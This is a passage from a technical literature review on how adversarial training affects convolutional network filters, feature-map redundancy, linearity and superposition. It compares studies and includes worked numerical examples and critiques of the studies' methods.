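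To quantify the change, they used a measure called fuzziness. It first converts each weight w into ρ = 1/(1 + |w|) and then averages the entropy over all N weights:

$$\text{Fuzziness} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\rho_i\log\rho_i + (1-\rho_i)\log(1-\rho_i)\right]$$

Fuzziness is zero for a weight of zero, highest for weights of 1 or −1, and low again for very large weights. In the first layer, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 on MNIST and from 0.28 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10. If all the weights in a layer had the same size, that size would have dropped from about 0.19 to 0.08 on MNIST and from 0.09 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10.

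However, lower fuzziness does not by itself mean that filters are degenerate. Halving every weight in a layer would usually lower fuzziness but leave filter sparsity, variance entropy and orthogonality unchanged. The more relevant finding is that most weights shrank while a few did not. Shen and colleagues alternated between clean and adversarial images during training, which may weaken the effect compared with training only on adversarial images.

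Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a similar change in both layers of another small network. It had two convolutional layers with 32 output channels each, and its task was to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. They first trained it normally and then continued with adversarial images at ε = 0.05. Their measure of sparsity is the ℓ1 norm of a layer's weights divided by their Euclidean norm:

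$$\bar{s}(W) = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_1}{\lVert W\rVert_2}$$

A lower ratio means a sparser layer. The second layer has 9,216 weights, so the ratio would be 96 if they all had the same absolute value and 1 if only one were nonzero. The ratio fell substantially in both layers after adversarial training. The second layer's filter banks also pointed in slightly fewer independent directions, which is a mild form of redundancy.

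But *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tested the same claims on ResNet-18, a much larger network, and concluded that adversarial training did not produce sparse or low-rank weights on CIFAR-10. The outputs of a low-rank layer depend on only a few independent combinations of its inputs. The paper's evidence concerns rank, so it tests redundancy better than it tests sparsity.

The table shows how the studies differ.

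| Study | Network | Dataset | Change after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Small convolutional network | MNIST | Three useful filters in the first layer, more concentrated weights in both convolutional layers |
| Shen and colleagues | LeNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Most weights shrink in the first layer, sometimes also in the second |
| Langenberg and colleagues | Two convolutional layers | Fashion-MNIST | Sparser weights in both layers |
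| *Truth or Backpropaganda?* | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | No general tendency to low-rank weights |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | 13 architectures | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Fewer empty filters and more varied shapes in deeper layers |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different layers. The LeNet study mainly describes the first layer, where Gavrikov and Keuper also found simpler filters in robust models. The greater variety of robust filters is clearest in the later layers of a WideResNet, and LeNet has no corresponding layers.

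Network size probably matters too. The standard LeNet reached only 63.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it is unlikely to have much surplus capacity for adversarial training to use. The dataset alone cannot explain the difference, because Shen and colleagues found shrinking weights on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The dataset may still contribute, since a network can rely on a few thresholds when images are nearly black and white.

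The results for the second layer are harder to reconcile by depth alone, but the studies also used different measures. Suppose that each of the 1,024 filters in Langenberg and colleagues' second layer had one weight of 1 or −1 in a random position and zeros elsewhere. The layer's ratio would be 32, a third of its maximum, so it would count as quite sparse. Yet no filter would be empty, and the layer's variance entropy and orthogonality would be close to those of random weights. A layer's weights can therefore become sparser while its filters remain varied. Nobody has applied both kinds of measure to the same small and large networks. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement remains.

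### Evidence from other norms and newer networks

No replication or direct extension of the 71-model comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is a 2024 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, which examines how much a network depends on each layer and does not analyze filter shapes. It compares 50 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. Keeping the architecture and training data the same removes two of the main weaknesses of the earlier comparison.

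For each layer, they replaced the learned weights with random ones and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed on 10,000 images. They repeated this three times and called the average change the layer's criticality. A value near zero means the network's output hardly depends on the layer's learned weights.

Average criticality rose with the perturbation budget used in training, with no clear difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. This supports the idea that adversarial training uses more of a network's capacity. It is also the best evidence that the effect may extend to ℓ2 training, though it does not show that ℓ2 training makes filters more varied. The result also mostly concerns the 1×1 filters of ResNet-50, which tended to be more critical than its 3×3 filters.

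Criticality rose most in the first two of the network's four stages and slightly in the third. In the fourth, it barely changed or even fell. This partly agrees with the 71-model study, in which the filters of ImageNet models also differed little near the end. It doesn't match the CIFAR results, where filter shapes differed most in the last fifth.

Another experiment suggests that the layers whose filters change shape the most are not necessarily the most important for robustness. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) retrained parts of robust CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary images. Retraining only the first two groups of layers removed the network's robustness, with little effect on clean accuracy. Later layers mattered more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

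Recent theory helps explain how ℓ∞ training can encourage sparsity without emptying deeper filters. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study the gradient of a network's output with respect to the pixels. They show that, for two-layer networks, a close relative of adversarial training penalises the ℓ1 norm of this gradient when the attacks are ℓ∞, so the output tends to depend strongly on only a few pixels. Under ℓ2 attacks, it penalises the ℓ2 norm instead. The gradient can become sparse even if the filters in deeper layers stay varied. But the proof covers only two-layer networks that are not convolutional, and it does not directly address filter shapes.

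Larger filters have hardly been studied. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit, shows that the 7×7 first-layer filters of a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 contain less fine detail than those of a standard one. Because these filters are in the first layer, which the 71-model study left out, the result adds little about deeper filters. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared the accuracy of networks with different filter sizes but did not compare the filters' structure. It found that larger filters do not necessarily improve robustness. They began to help noticeably at an image size of 128×128, but the study still recommends 3×3 filters.

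No comparison of the filters in robust and standard ConvNeXt models seems to have been published. This is the most important gap in the research, because robust ConvNeXt models are among the strongest convolutional networks for ImageNet. Most of ConvNeXt's spatial filters are 7×7, and each processes a single channel. In standard models, these filters fall into a few recurring shapes. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* reports that a reduced ConvNeXt with only eight fixed filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own. High variety may therefore be less useful in such networks than in those with 3×3 filters. Comparing robust and standard models could test this.

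## Feature maps that repeat each other in robust networks

Gavrikov and Keuper found more varied filters in the deeper layers of robust models, but Carletti and colleagues found that the feature maps of robust models repeat each other more. Both results can be true, because feature maps depend on the image, the biases and the ReLUs as well as the filters.

### More redundancy at higher training budgets

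Carletti and colleagues compared networks trained with different perturbation budgets. A budget of 0 means standard training.

| Dataset | Architectures | Training budgets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ℓ2: 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and wide versions of ResNet-50 | ℓ2: 0, 0.5, 3, 5; ℓ∞: 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 (in 255ths) |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, an older convolutional network | ℓ2: 0, 3 |

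The CIFAR networks were all trained for the study, with the same weight decay and number of epochs. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one between 71 public models and their standard counterparts, where training recipes differed. But most of the CIFAR perturbation budgets (ε) are far above the usual 0.5. At ε = 4, the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 46.54% of clean images correctly, so results at the top of the range come from poor classifiers.

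In the ℓ2-trained networks, two measures of redundancy rose with the training budget: the number of feature maps with a near-copy (a cosine similarity above 0.95) and the average similarity over all pairs of active maps. The effect was strongest in the wide networks.

The number of redundant maps is hard to compare between networks of different widths, because a network with four times as many channels has four times as many redundant maps if the share stays the same. The average similarity doesn't have this problem.

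The number of redundant maps also depends on how many maps are active, and robust networks activate their maps on more images. Suppose that, for some image, a standard network has 40 of its 64 maps active, all different, while a robust network has all 64 active, of which 26 are unique and 38 form 19 similar pairs. The robust network has 38 redundant maps and the standard network has none, but the robust network also has more distinct maps (45 compared with 40). Carletti and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct maps, which they call the effective number of channels, falls in robust networks. Their plots show the redundant maps and the average similarity, which support that conclusion only indirectly.

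### How varied filters can produce similar maps

Take the orthogonal filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), which copy the left and the right pixel of each pair, and slide them along a row of pixels that gets steadily brighter:

```
Pixels           5  6  7  8  9
Filter (1, 0)    5  6  7  8
Filter (0, 1)    6  7  8  9
```

The cosine similarity of the two maps is

$$\frac{5\cdot 6+6\cdot 7+7\cdot 8+8\cdot 9}{\sqrt{174}\,\sqrt{230}} = \frac{200}{200.05} > 0.999$$

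The filters have the highest possible orthogonality score, but their maps are redundant by the 0.95 criterion. The same filters gave a similarity of only 0.89 on the earlier row 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 with zeros on either side. The new row changes less from pixel to pixel relative to its brightness, so shifting it by one pixel makes less difference.

The reverse can happen with identical filters. Two filters that both copy a single pixel, but have cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.7, produce these maps:

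| Pixel value | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with cutoff 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Map with cutoff 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Their similarity is 0.14 / (0.768 × 0.2), or about 0.91, so they do not count as redundant. Only the biases differ, so the orthogonality score is 0.

Belmekki and colleagues propose a stricter condition, that filters should not overlap at any shift. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) violate it because they coincide when one moves by a pixel. In simulations, training pairs of filters towards this condition made their feature maps less similar in every run. Applying the condition to the initial weights of a small standard network raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.66% to 79.16%.

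However, two filters on a single channel can meet the condition exactly only if one of them is entirely zero. Sliding one filter over another works like multiplying two polynomials, and the product of two nonzero polynomials is never zero. Belmekki and colleagues define similarity by the product of the maps without dividing by their size, so some of the reduction in the simulations may have come from the filters shrinking.

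The examples show that filter diversity and map redundancy can rise together, but not that they do in robust networks. Neither Gavrikov and Keuper nor Carletti and colleagues measured both in the same networks. Gavrikov and Keuper studied ℓ∞-trained models, while Carletti and colleagues' main results come from ℓ2 training.

### Maps that are almost always active

Carletti and colleagues call a feature map densely active if at least 95% of its activations exceed a small cutoff. They counted the maps that are densely active for every image in a dataset. Robust networks had more of these maps in every architecture and dataset, and the number usually rose with the training budget.

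Such maps make a network behave more linearly. A ReLU has no effect on a unit whose input is always positive. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(2x + 1) always equals 2x + 1. If the next unit multiplies this by 3, the result is 6x + 3, which a single linear unit could compute. A network can compute something more complex than a weighted sum only if it has ReLUs that switch on and off.

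Carletti and colleagues measured activations at the end of each block, so their results do not show that whole blocks of a robust ResNet become linear. The ReLUs inside a block may still switch on and off. A ResNet block also adds its input to its result before the last ReLU. That input usually comes from another ReLU and cannot be negative, so a channel that is positive after one block tends to stay positive after the next. The same always-active channel can therefore be counted in several blocks.

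Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) also found, using a different experiment, that robust networks are more linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, they calculated exactly where a network's ReLUs switch along a straight line between two images. Between these points the network is linear. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the image. The reduction was especially large for DiffAI, a form of certified training. But a ReLU that is always off removes a switching point just as one that is always on does, and certified training tends to produce inactive ReLUs. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether the linearity causes the robustness or results from it.

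Carletti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the always-active maps act like gates, controlling how much information passes through the others. In the simplest case, the network would multiply the two groups of maps together. Ordinary convolutional layers add channels instead of multiplying them, so a network could only approximate such a gate, for example by using an always-active map to push other maps below zero.

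### Other reasons for high similarity

Always-active maps could also raise the measured redundancy even when they don't repeat each other, because two maps with only positive values always have a cosine similarity above zero.

If the activations of two unrelated maps follow the same bell curve before the ReLU, their expected similarity after it is about 0.32 when half the activations are positive and about 0.75 when 95% are. A rise in average similarity could therefore come from denser activation alone. Denser activation explains the count of redundant maps less well, because unrelated maps reach a similarity of 0.95 only if their average activation is more than four times the standard deviation.

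Smoothness is another possible cause. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that robust models tend to have smooth filters, which suppress fine detail, but notes that this argument may hold only for the first layer. If the first layer produces smoother maps, even orthogonal filters in the second layer give similar results, like the two filters applied to the row 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. This explanation fits the robust ImageNet networks with smooth first-layer filters better than the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR networks, where many first-layer filters only combine the colour channels at a single pixel.

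### What centring would change

Centred correlation subtracts the average of each map before computing the cosine. This removes the effect of a uniform background, but the result can go either way:

| Maps | Cosine similarity | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) on 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.9997 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) on 7, 8, 7, 8, 7 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) on 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, with zeros on either side | 0.89 | 0.60 |
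| Cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.7 on 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the maps have the same pattern at slightly different brightness, so centring makes them look even more alike. In the second row, one map is high exactly where the other is low, and only the centred measure detects this. The redundancy in robust networks should remain after centring if smoothness causes it, but much of it should disappear if the cause is a high average.

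Two other studies used centred measures on robust networks, whereas Carletti and colleagues did not report centred correlations. Nanda and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 attacks at ε = 3. They picked units at random from the last layer before the classifier and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how well this subset preserved the similarities between images. A CKA of 1 means the similarities are perfectly preserved. In the robust network, a random 10% of the 2,048 units scored above 0.9, and the standard network needed far more units for the same score. Two separate random samples of 10% from the robust network had a CKA of about 0.8 with each other, while the standard network needed samples of 20% to reach a similar value.

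This makes it unlikely that high averages explain all of the redundancy, but it does not show that individual maps are copies of each other. If 2,048 units vary in only 50 independent ways, a few hundred of them can represent the whole layer even though no two are proportional. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on correlated units, which made almost no difference to this kind of redundancy. Each unit is also a single number per image, so the test does not measure whether maps have the same spatial pattern.

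Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found a smaller difference. They applied principal component analysis, which centres the data, to the activations of networks on about 3,000 ImageNet images. The variance of the n-th component fell roughly in proportion to

$$n^{-\alpha}$$

A larger α means that fewer components hold most of the variance. In a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, α was higher in the robust version at every layer examined, but the study describes the robust activations as only slightly lower-dimensional. Across 40 networks with varied architectures, robust accuracy and α were only weakly correlated (R = 0.36), and the correlation depended on how the layer for comparison was chosen. The robust versions also had fewer units that responded most to fine stripes, which is consistent with smoothness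 as a cause.

*One Bit Matters* (2018) concludes that last-layer feature maps become less redundant as a network becomes more robust, which seems to contradict the findings above, but it uses "redundant" to mean having surplus information. The study estimated the entropy of the maps, roughly the amount of information in them, and found that it fell as accuracy under three attacks rose. Maps that copy each other also contain less information in total, so lower entropy is compatible with more repetition.

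### Redundant units in wide standard networks

Adversarial training is not the only cause of redundancy. Carletti and colleagues found more redundant maps in wide standard networks than in narrow ones. This agrees with earlier work by Casper and colleagues, who varied the width of several architectures from a quarter to four times the normal size. For each layer, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. If a layer with 64 units needs 40 components, it has 24 redundant units.

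In most of the networks tested, doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant units. The exception was Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network. The number of redundant units also grew when the networks learned random labels, so redundancy is not a sign that a network has learned anything useful about the images. The number of non-redundant units grew more slowly, so a wide network can have a higher share of redundant units than a narrow one and still represent more.

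A unit can be redundant by this definition without resembling any other single unit, since it only has to be a weighted sum of several. Carletti and colleagues count only near-copies, so they would miss such units. Principal component analysis removes the effect of high averages. Applying it to the same robust networks at several widths would show whether adversarial training adds to the redundancy that width already produces.

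Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, describe how extra units become redundant in standard networks. They kept random subsets of the units in the last layer and switched off the rest without retraining. In a wide CIFAR-10 network with 512 units in this layer, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. Linear regression on such a subset could also reconstruct the full layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise. They call these subsets clones. Adding units beyond a critical number produces more clones instead of new features.

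Clones appeared only when the network trained with weight decay and reached zero error on its training images. Robust networks probably don't reach zero training error at large perturbation budgets. The CIFAR-10 network at ε = 3 misclassifies about 41% of clean test images and far more under attack, so it is unlikely to fit its adversarial training images perfectly. Yet redundancy rises at these budgets, when it should fall if clones were the only cause. Adversarial training therefore seems to produce redundancy in some other way, for instance through smoother signals.

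### Retraining only the final classifier

The last layer of these networks is a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the layers before it. Carletti and colleagues kept all the other layers of their robust networks fixed and trained a new classifier on clean images for 15 epochs. They measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD and the same budget as in training. The table shows the results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

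| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% | 67.69% | 22.85% | 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

At ε = 3, the new classifier gained more than eight points of clean accuracy but lost over 60% of the robust accuracy. The features must have contained useful information that the original classifier did not use because attackers could easily change it. Copies of features cannot explain the gain. If one feature is u and another is 2u, any weighted sum of the two is a multiple of u, so a linear classifier can do no more with both than with u alone.

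The changes were smaller on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 at ε = 3, clean accuracy rose from 62.83% to 64.06% and robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 34.53%.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had reported that retraining only the final layers on clean images does not reduce robustness, and that robustness rose slightly when only the last few layers were new. Perturbation size may explain much of the disagreement with Carletti and colleagues. At ε = 0.5, they also found almost no loss on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.6 points. The large losses occur at perturbations several times larger.

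It is less clear why a robust network keeps features that its classifier does not use. Terzi, Achille and colleagues start from a similar puzzle in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. One can reconstruct an image from a robust network's features, although classification should need much less information. Carletti and colleagues suggest that the unused features date from early in training, when the attacks were still too weak to make the network discard them. One could test this by saving copies of a network throughout training and retraining the classifier on each.

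### Reliance on colour and the capacity argument

Carletti and colleagues infer that robust networks have less effective capacity, because redundant maps leave fewer distinct channels and always-active maps leave fewer useful ReLUs. They argue that such a network handles complex patterns poorly and relies instead on simple features such as colour, and they tested this claim in two ways.

First, they replaced every pixel in an image with the image's average colour. On CIFAR-10, the standard network classified 8% of these images correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while robust networks reached between 15.57% and 17.57%. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 classified 0.26% correctly and the most robust version 0.43%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Second, they drew a coloured frame around otherwise unchanged images. A frame five pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet image, but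 it reduced the accuracy of robust networks more than twice as much as that of standard ones.

These tests show that robust networks rely more on colour, but this may be because average colour is difficult to attack rather than because the networks have limited capacity. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift the average of one colour channel in a CIFAR image by at most four of the 256 brightness levels. Adversarial training should therefore favour the use of colour in a network of any capacity. The coloured frame changes the average far more than the attacks in training could, so it is not surprising that it does more damage.

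The retrained classifiers also complicate the argument because they show that the network leaves useful information in its last layer unused. Carletti and colleagues accept this and conclude that robust networks have less capacity and also fail to use all of what remains. *On the limitations of adversarial training for robust image classification* (Carletti, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) makes the more cautious claim that robust networks do not use their capacity efficiently. This claim fits the evidence better, because similar maps and unused features both suggest inefficiency but do not measure how much a network can represent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tried to count features more directly and found that adversarial training reduces their number in narrow networks but increases it in wide ones, where Carletti and colleagues saw the most redundancy.

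## Whether robust networks represent fewer features

More repetition between feature maps could mean that a robust network represents fewer distinct features of an image. Counting channels cannot show whether this is so, because a network can represent more features than it has channels.

### Features, superposition and interference

At any one position in an image, a layer has one activation per channel. Researchers often treat a feature, such as "striped" or "furry", as a direction in the space of these activations. If feature i has direction fᵢ (of length 1) and strength aᵢ, the activations h are approximately

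$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

The network can read the strength of feature j by projecting h onto that feature's direction:

$$f_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with n channels can have at most n perpendicular directions. Superposition means that the layer represents more than n features, with some interference between them.

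Suppose a layer has two channels and five features, with directions spaced 72° apart. When one feature is fully active, the readout for each of its two neighbours is 0.31, even though those neighbours are absent. A bias of −0.31 and a ReLU remove this false signal. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, its readout is 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the bias. Superposition therefore works well as long as features are rarely active together.

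### How an attacker adds up small errors

An attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary images rarely contain. Suppose that 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Each then has a cosine of about 0.2, positive or negative, with each of the other 99. An attacker who can shift every feature's strength by 0.05 chooses the signs so that all the interference adds up, and the reading of one target feature shifts by about

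$$0.05 \times (1 + 99 \times 0.2) \approx 1.04$$

Without interference, the shift would be 0.05. Under an ℓ2 budget, the gain from interference is much smaller. The squared cosines of a feature with all 100 features, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5, so the attacker can shift the reading √5 ≈ 2.24 times as far as without interference. Real attackers change pixels, and one pixel affects many features, so they cannot set each feature separately.

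*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, possibly the main one. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

### Toy models with known features

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

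$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to zero if it ignores it. The sum of the squared lengths, divided by 20, therefore gives the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. They found that rarer features led to more superposition, and that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that each feature interfered with only one other.

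They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, and these had fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. In the networks whose interference they plotted, the average interference between different features was about twice as high without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

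Interference can certainly cause vulnerability in such models. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k in a linear network with a narrow hidden layer:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{T}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here Wₑ maps the input to the hidden layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

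Stevinson and colleagues found a different result in image classifiers. They trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the classifier. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, interference between the classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Superposition of the classes is therefore enough to cause vulnerability, but not necessary for it.

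### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNets

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They trained SAEs on ResNet-18s for ImageNet with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Whether the SAE could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, its error fell as the network's robustness rose. (The paper gives the layers 256 to 2,048 channels, which fits a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.)

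They reason that a layer with more superposition has more features to reconstruct, and more of them active at once, so the SAE makes larger errors. They could not think of any change in the network besides reduced superposition that would lower the error, but more repetitive feature maps could also lower it.

A layer with 64 channels has no superposition if each channel is a separate feature. But if 20 equally strong features are active at a time, an SAE that finds all 64 and can use only eight at once misses 12 of the 20, or 60% of the squared activation. In a second 64-channel layer, every channel is a weighted sum of the same two signals, and the network packs five features into those two dimensions, as in the star. An SAE can reconstruct any point on a plane from four directions (left, right, up and down), using at most two at once, so its error is zero even though the features interfere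 heavily.

Robust networks seem to have more repetitive feature maps than standard ones and, as Kong and colleagues found, slightly lower-dimensional activations. Using fewer dimensions can increase interference. When Stevinson and colleagues raised the weight decay of a transformer, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and interference predicted the side effects of attacks much better.

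The same ambiguity affects language models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that an SAE's error was 2.65% lower on an adversarially trained GPT-2 Small than on a standard one. The variance of the activations was also concentrated in fewer components. This concentration may itself explain the lower error, although Elimadi treats it as independent support for a simpler representation. Training SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as each network's activations would help test this. If the error were still lower on the vectors matched to the robust network, fewer features would not be needed to explain the difference.

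Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions an image activates. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks exploit many interfering features. However, an SAE may also use more directions to reconstruct any activations unlike those it was trained on, so random noise of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

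### Feature counts that rise in deep layers

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses SAEs to count features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the SAE's total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares count as four features, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. Copies of a channel alone do not raise the count, because the SAE can represent them with one direction.

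In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the feature count by up to 50% in early layers but raised it up to fourfold in deep ones. The increase in deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. In smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the count could double with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. The paper concludes that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them otherwise. This could also explain why the results on ImageNet, a much harder task, look like a reduction.

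The pattern by depth resembles the one for filters on CIFAR-10, where robust models have simpler first layers and more varied deeper ones. The counts are still uncertain because the SAEs have a fixed penalty on the size of their activations, which allows more directions to be used in a layer with larger activations. Unless the layer's activations are rescaled first, the count could rise merely because adversarial training changed their size.

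*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a network's capacity affects which robust features it can represent. For each of several architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 robust models and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. They suggest that classifying these images correctly depends on robust features that small networks cannot represent, although they did not count features.

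### Does adversarial training drop non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that images contain two kinds of useful features. Robust features still indicate the correct class under attack, while non-robust features help on clean images but can indicate the wrong class after a small perturbation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making networks drop non-robust features.

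The test used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. The 30 robust features had an amplitude of 6.0, and the 70 non-robust features had an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, where 88% and 90% of features were inactive on average, the standard network kept all 100, so adversarial training caused the loss.

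But the amplitudes make this result almost inevitable. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, and the strong features determine nearly all of that length. The following figures are calculated from the published recipe for the data:

| Share of inactive features | Attack budget | Length of the entire non-robust part |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.50 |

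An attacker could erase every non-robust feature in a typical input without using the full budget. Ignoring all 70 would also add little to the network's reconstruction error, since they make up only 0.3% of the input's average squared length. The experiment shows that a network stops representing signals that are both weak and unreliable. It is weaker evidence about image features, which can be easy to attack but very useful for classification. Elimadi acknowledges that a reconstruction task only approximates the original distinction. A better test would use a range of amplitudes below and above the budget.

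Another experiment in the same paper weakens the explanation, because adversarial training still made the network drop more features when all 100 had the same amplitude. No feature was less robust than any other, so something else must have caused the network to drop more of them, such as a benefit from avoiding interference. Elimadi also selected the range of sparsity levels because the effect was consistent there.

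The paper reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the retained ones did. But it gives the formula for interference as WWᵀ. Since W has 20 rows and 100 columns, this is a 20×20 matrix that compares hidden units. Comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100×100. This may be only a slip in the text. Even if the paper used the correct matrix, it seems to have rescaled the dropped features' columns to length 1. Those columns are shorter than 0.01, so rescaling would magnify whatever small values training left in them.

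### Which detectors robust networks gain and lose

For real networks, Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, which compares each channel's feature maps with images in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts. For each concept, it scores the channel by dividing the area where the map and the outline overlap by the total area they cover. It then labels the channel with the highest-scoring concept.

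In GoogLeNet, the robust version had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors. AlexNet changed in the same direction, losing 30 dog detectors, 13 cat detectors and 11 person detectors while gaining 40 for sky and 12 for ceilings. The gains in colour and texture detectors were often largest in the higher layers.

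Robust units also responded to fewer concepts than non-robust units, 22.43 on average compared with 26.07. This could be because there is less superposition, with fewer features sharing a channel, or because the features are simpler. Network Dissection cannot distinguish these explanations. It gives each channel one main label, so it does not count features that spread across several channels or that have no name.

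The shift may not be specific to robustness either. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, without any attacks, also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard one. The detector labels are also a poor guide to how a network classifies images. Chen and colleagues showed networks images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Although robust networks had more texture detectors, they followed the shape in 67% of the images they classified correctly by either shape or texture, compared with 25% for standard networks.

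### What theory predicts about the filters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that adversarial training cleans up existing features without adding or removing any. In their model, an image is a combination of a few patterns from a set of d perpendicular ones, plus noise. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network gives many weight vectors roughly this form, leaving out constants:

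$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} M_{j'}$$

M_j is the pattern that the unit detects, and k is the typical number of patterns in an image. The sum is a faint mixture of all the other patterns. With d = 10,000 and k = 50, the mixture changes the unit's response to a typical image of length 1 by about 0.005. But a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the patterns, changes the response by 0.05. Many units contain a similar mixture, so one perturbation affects them all.

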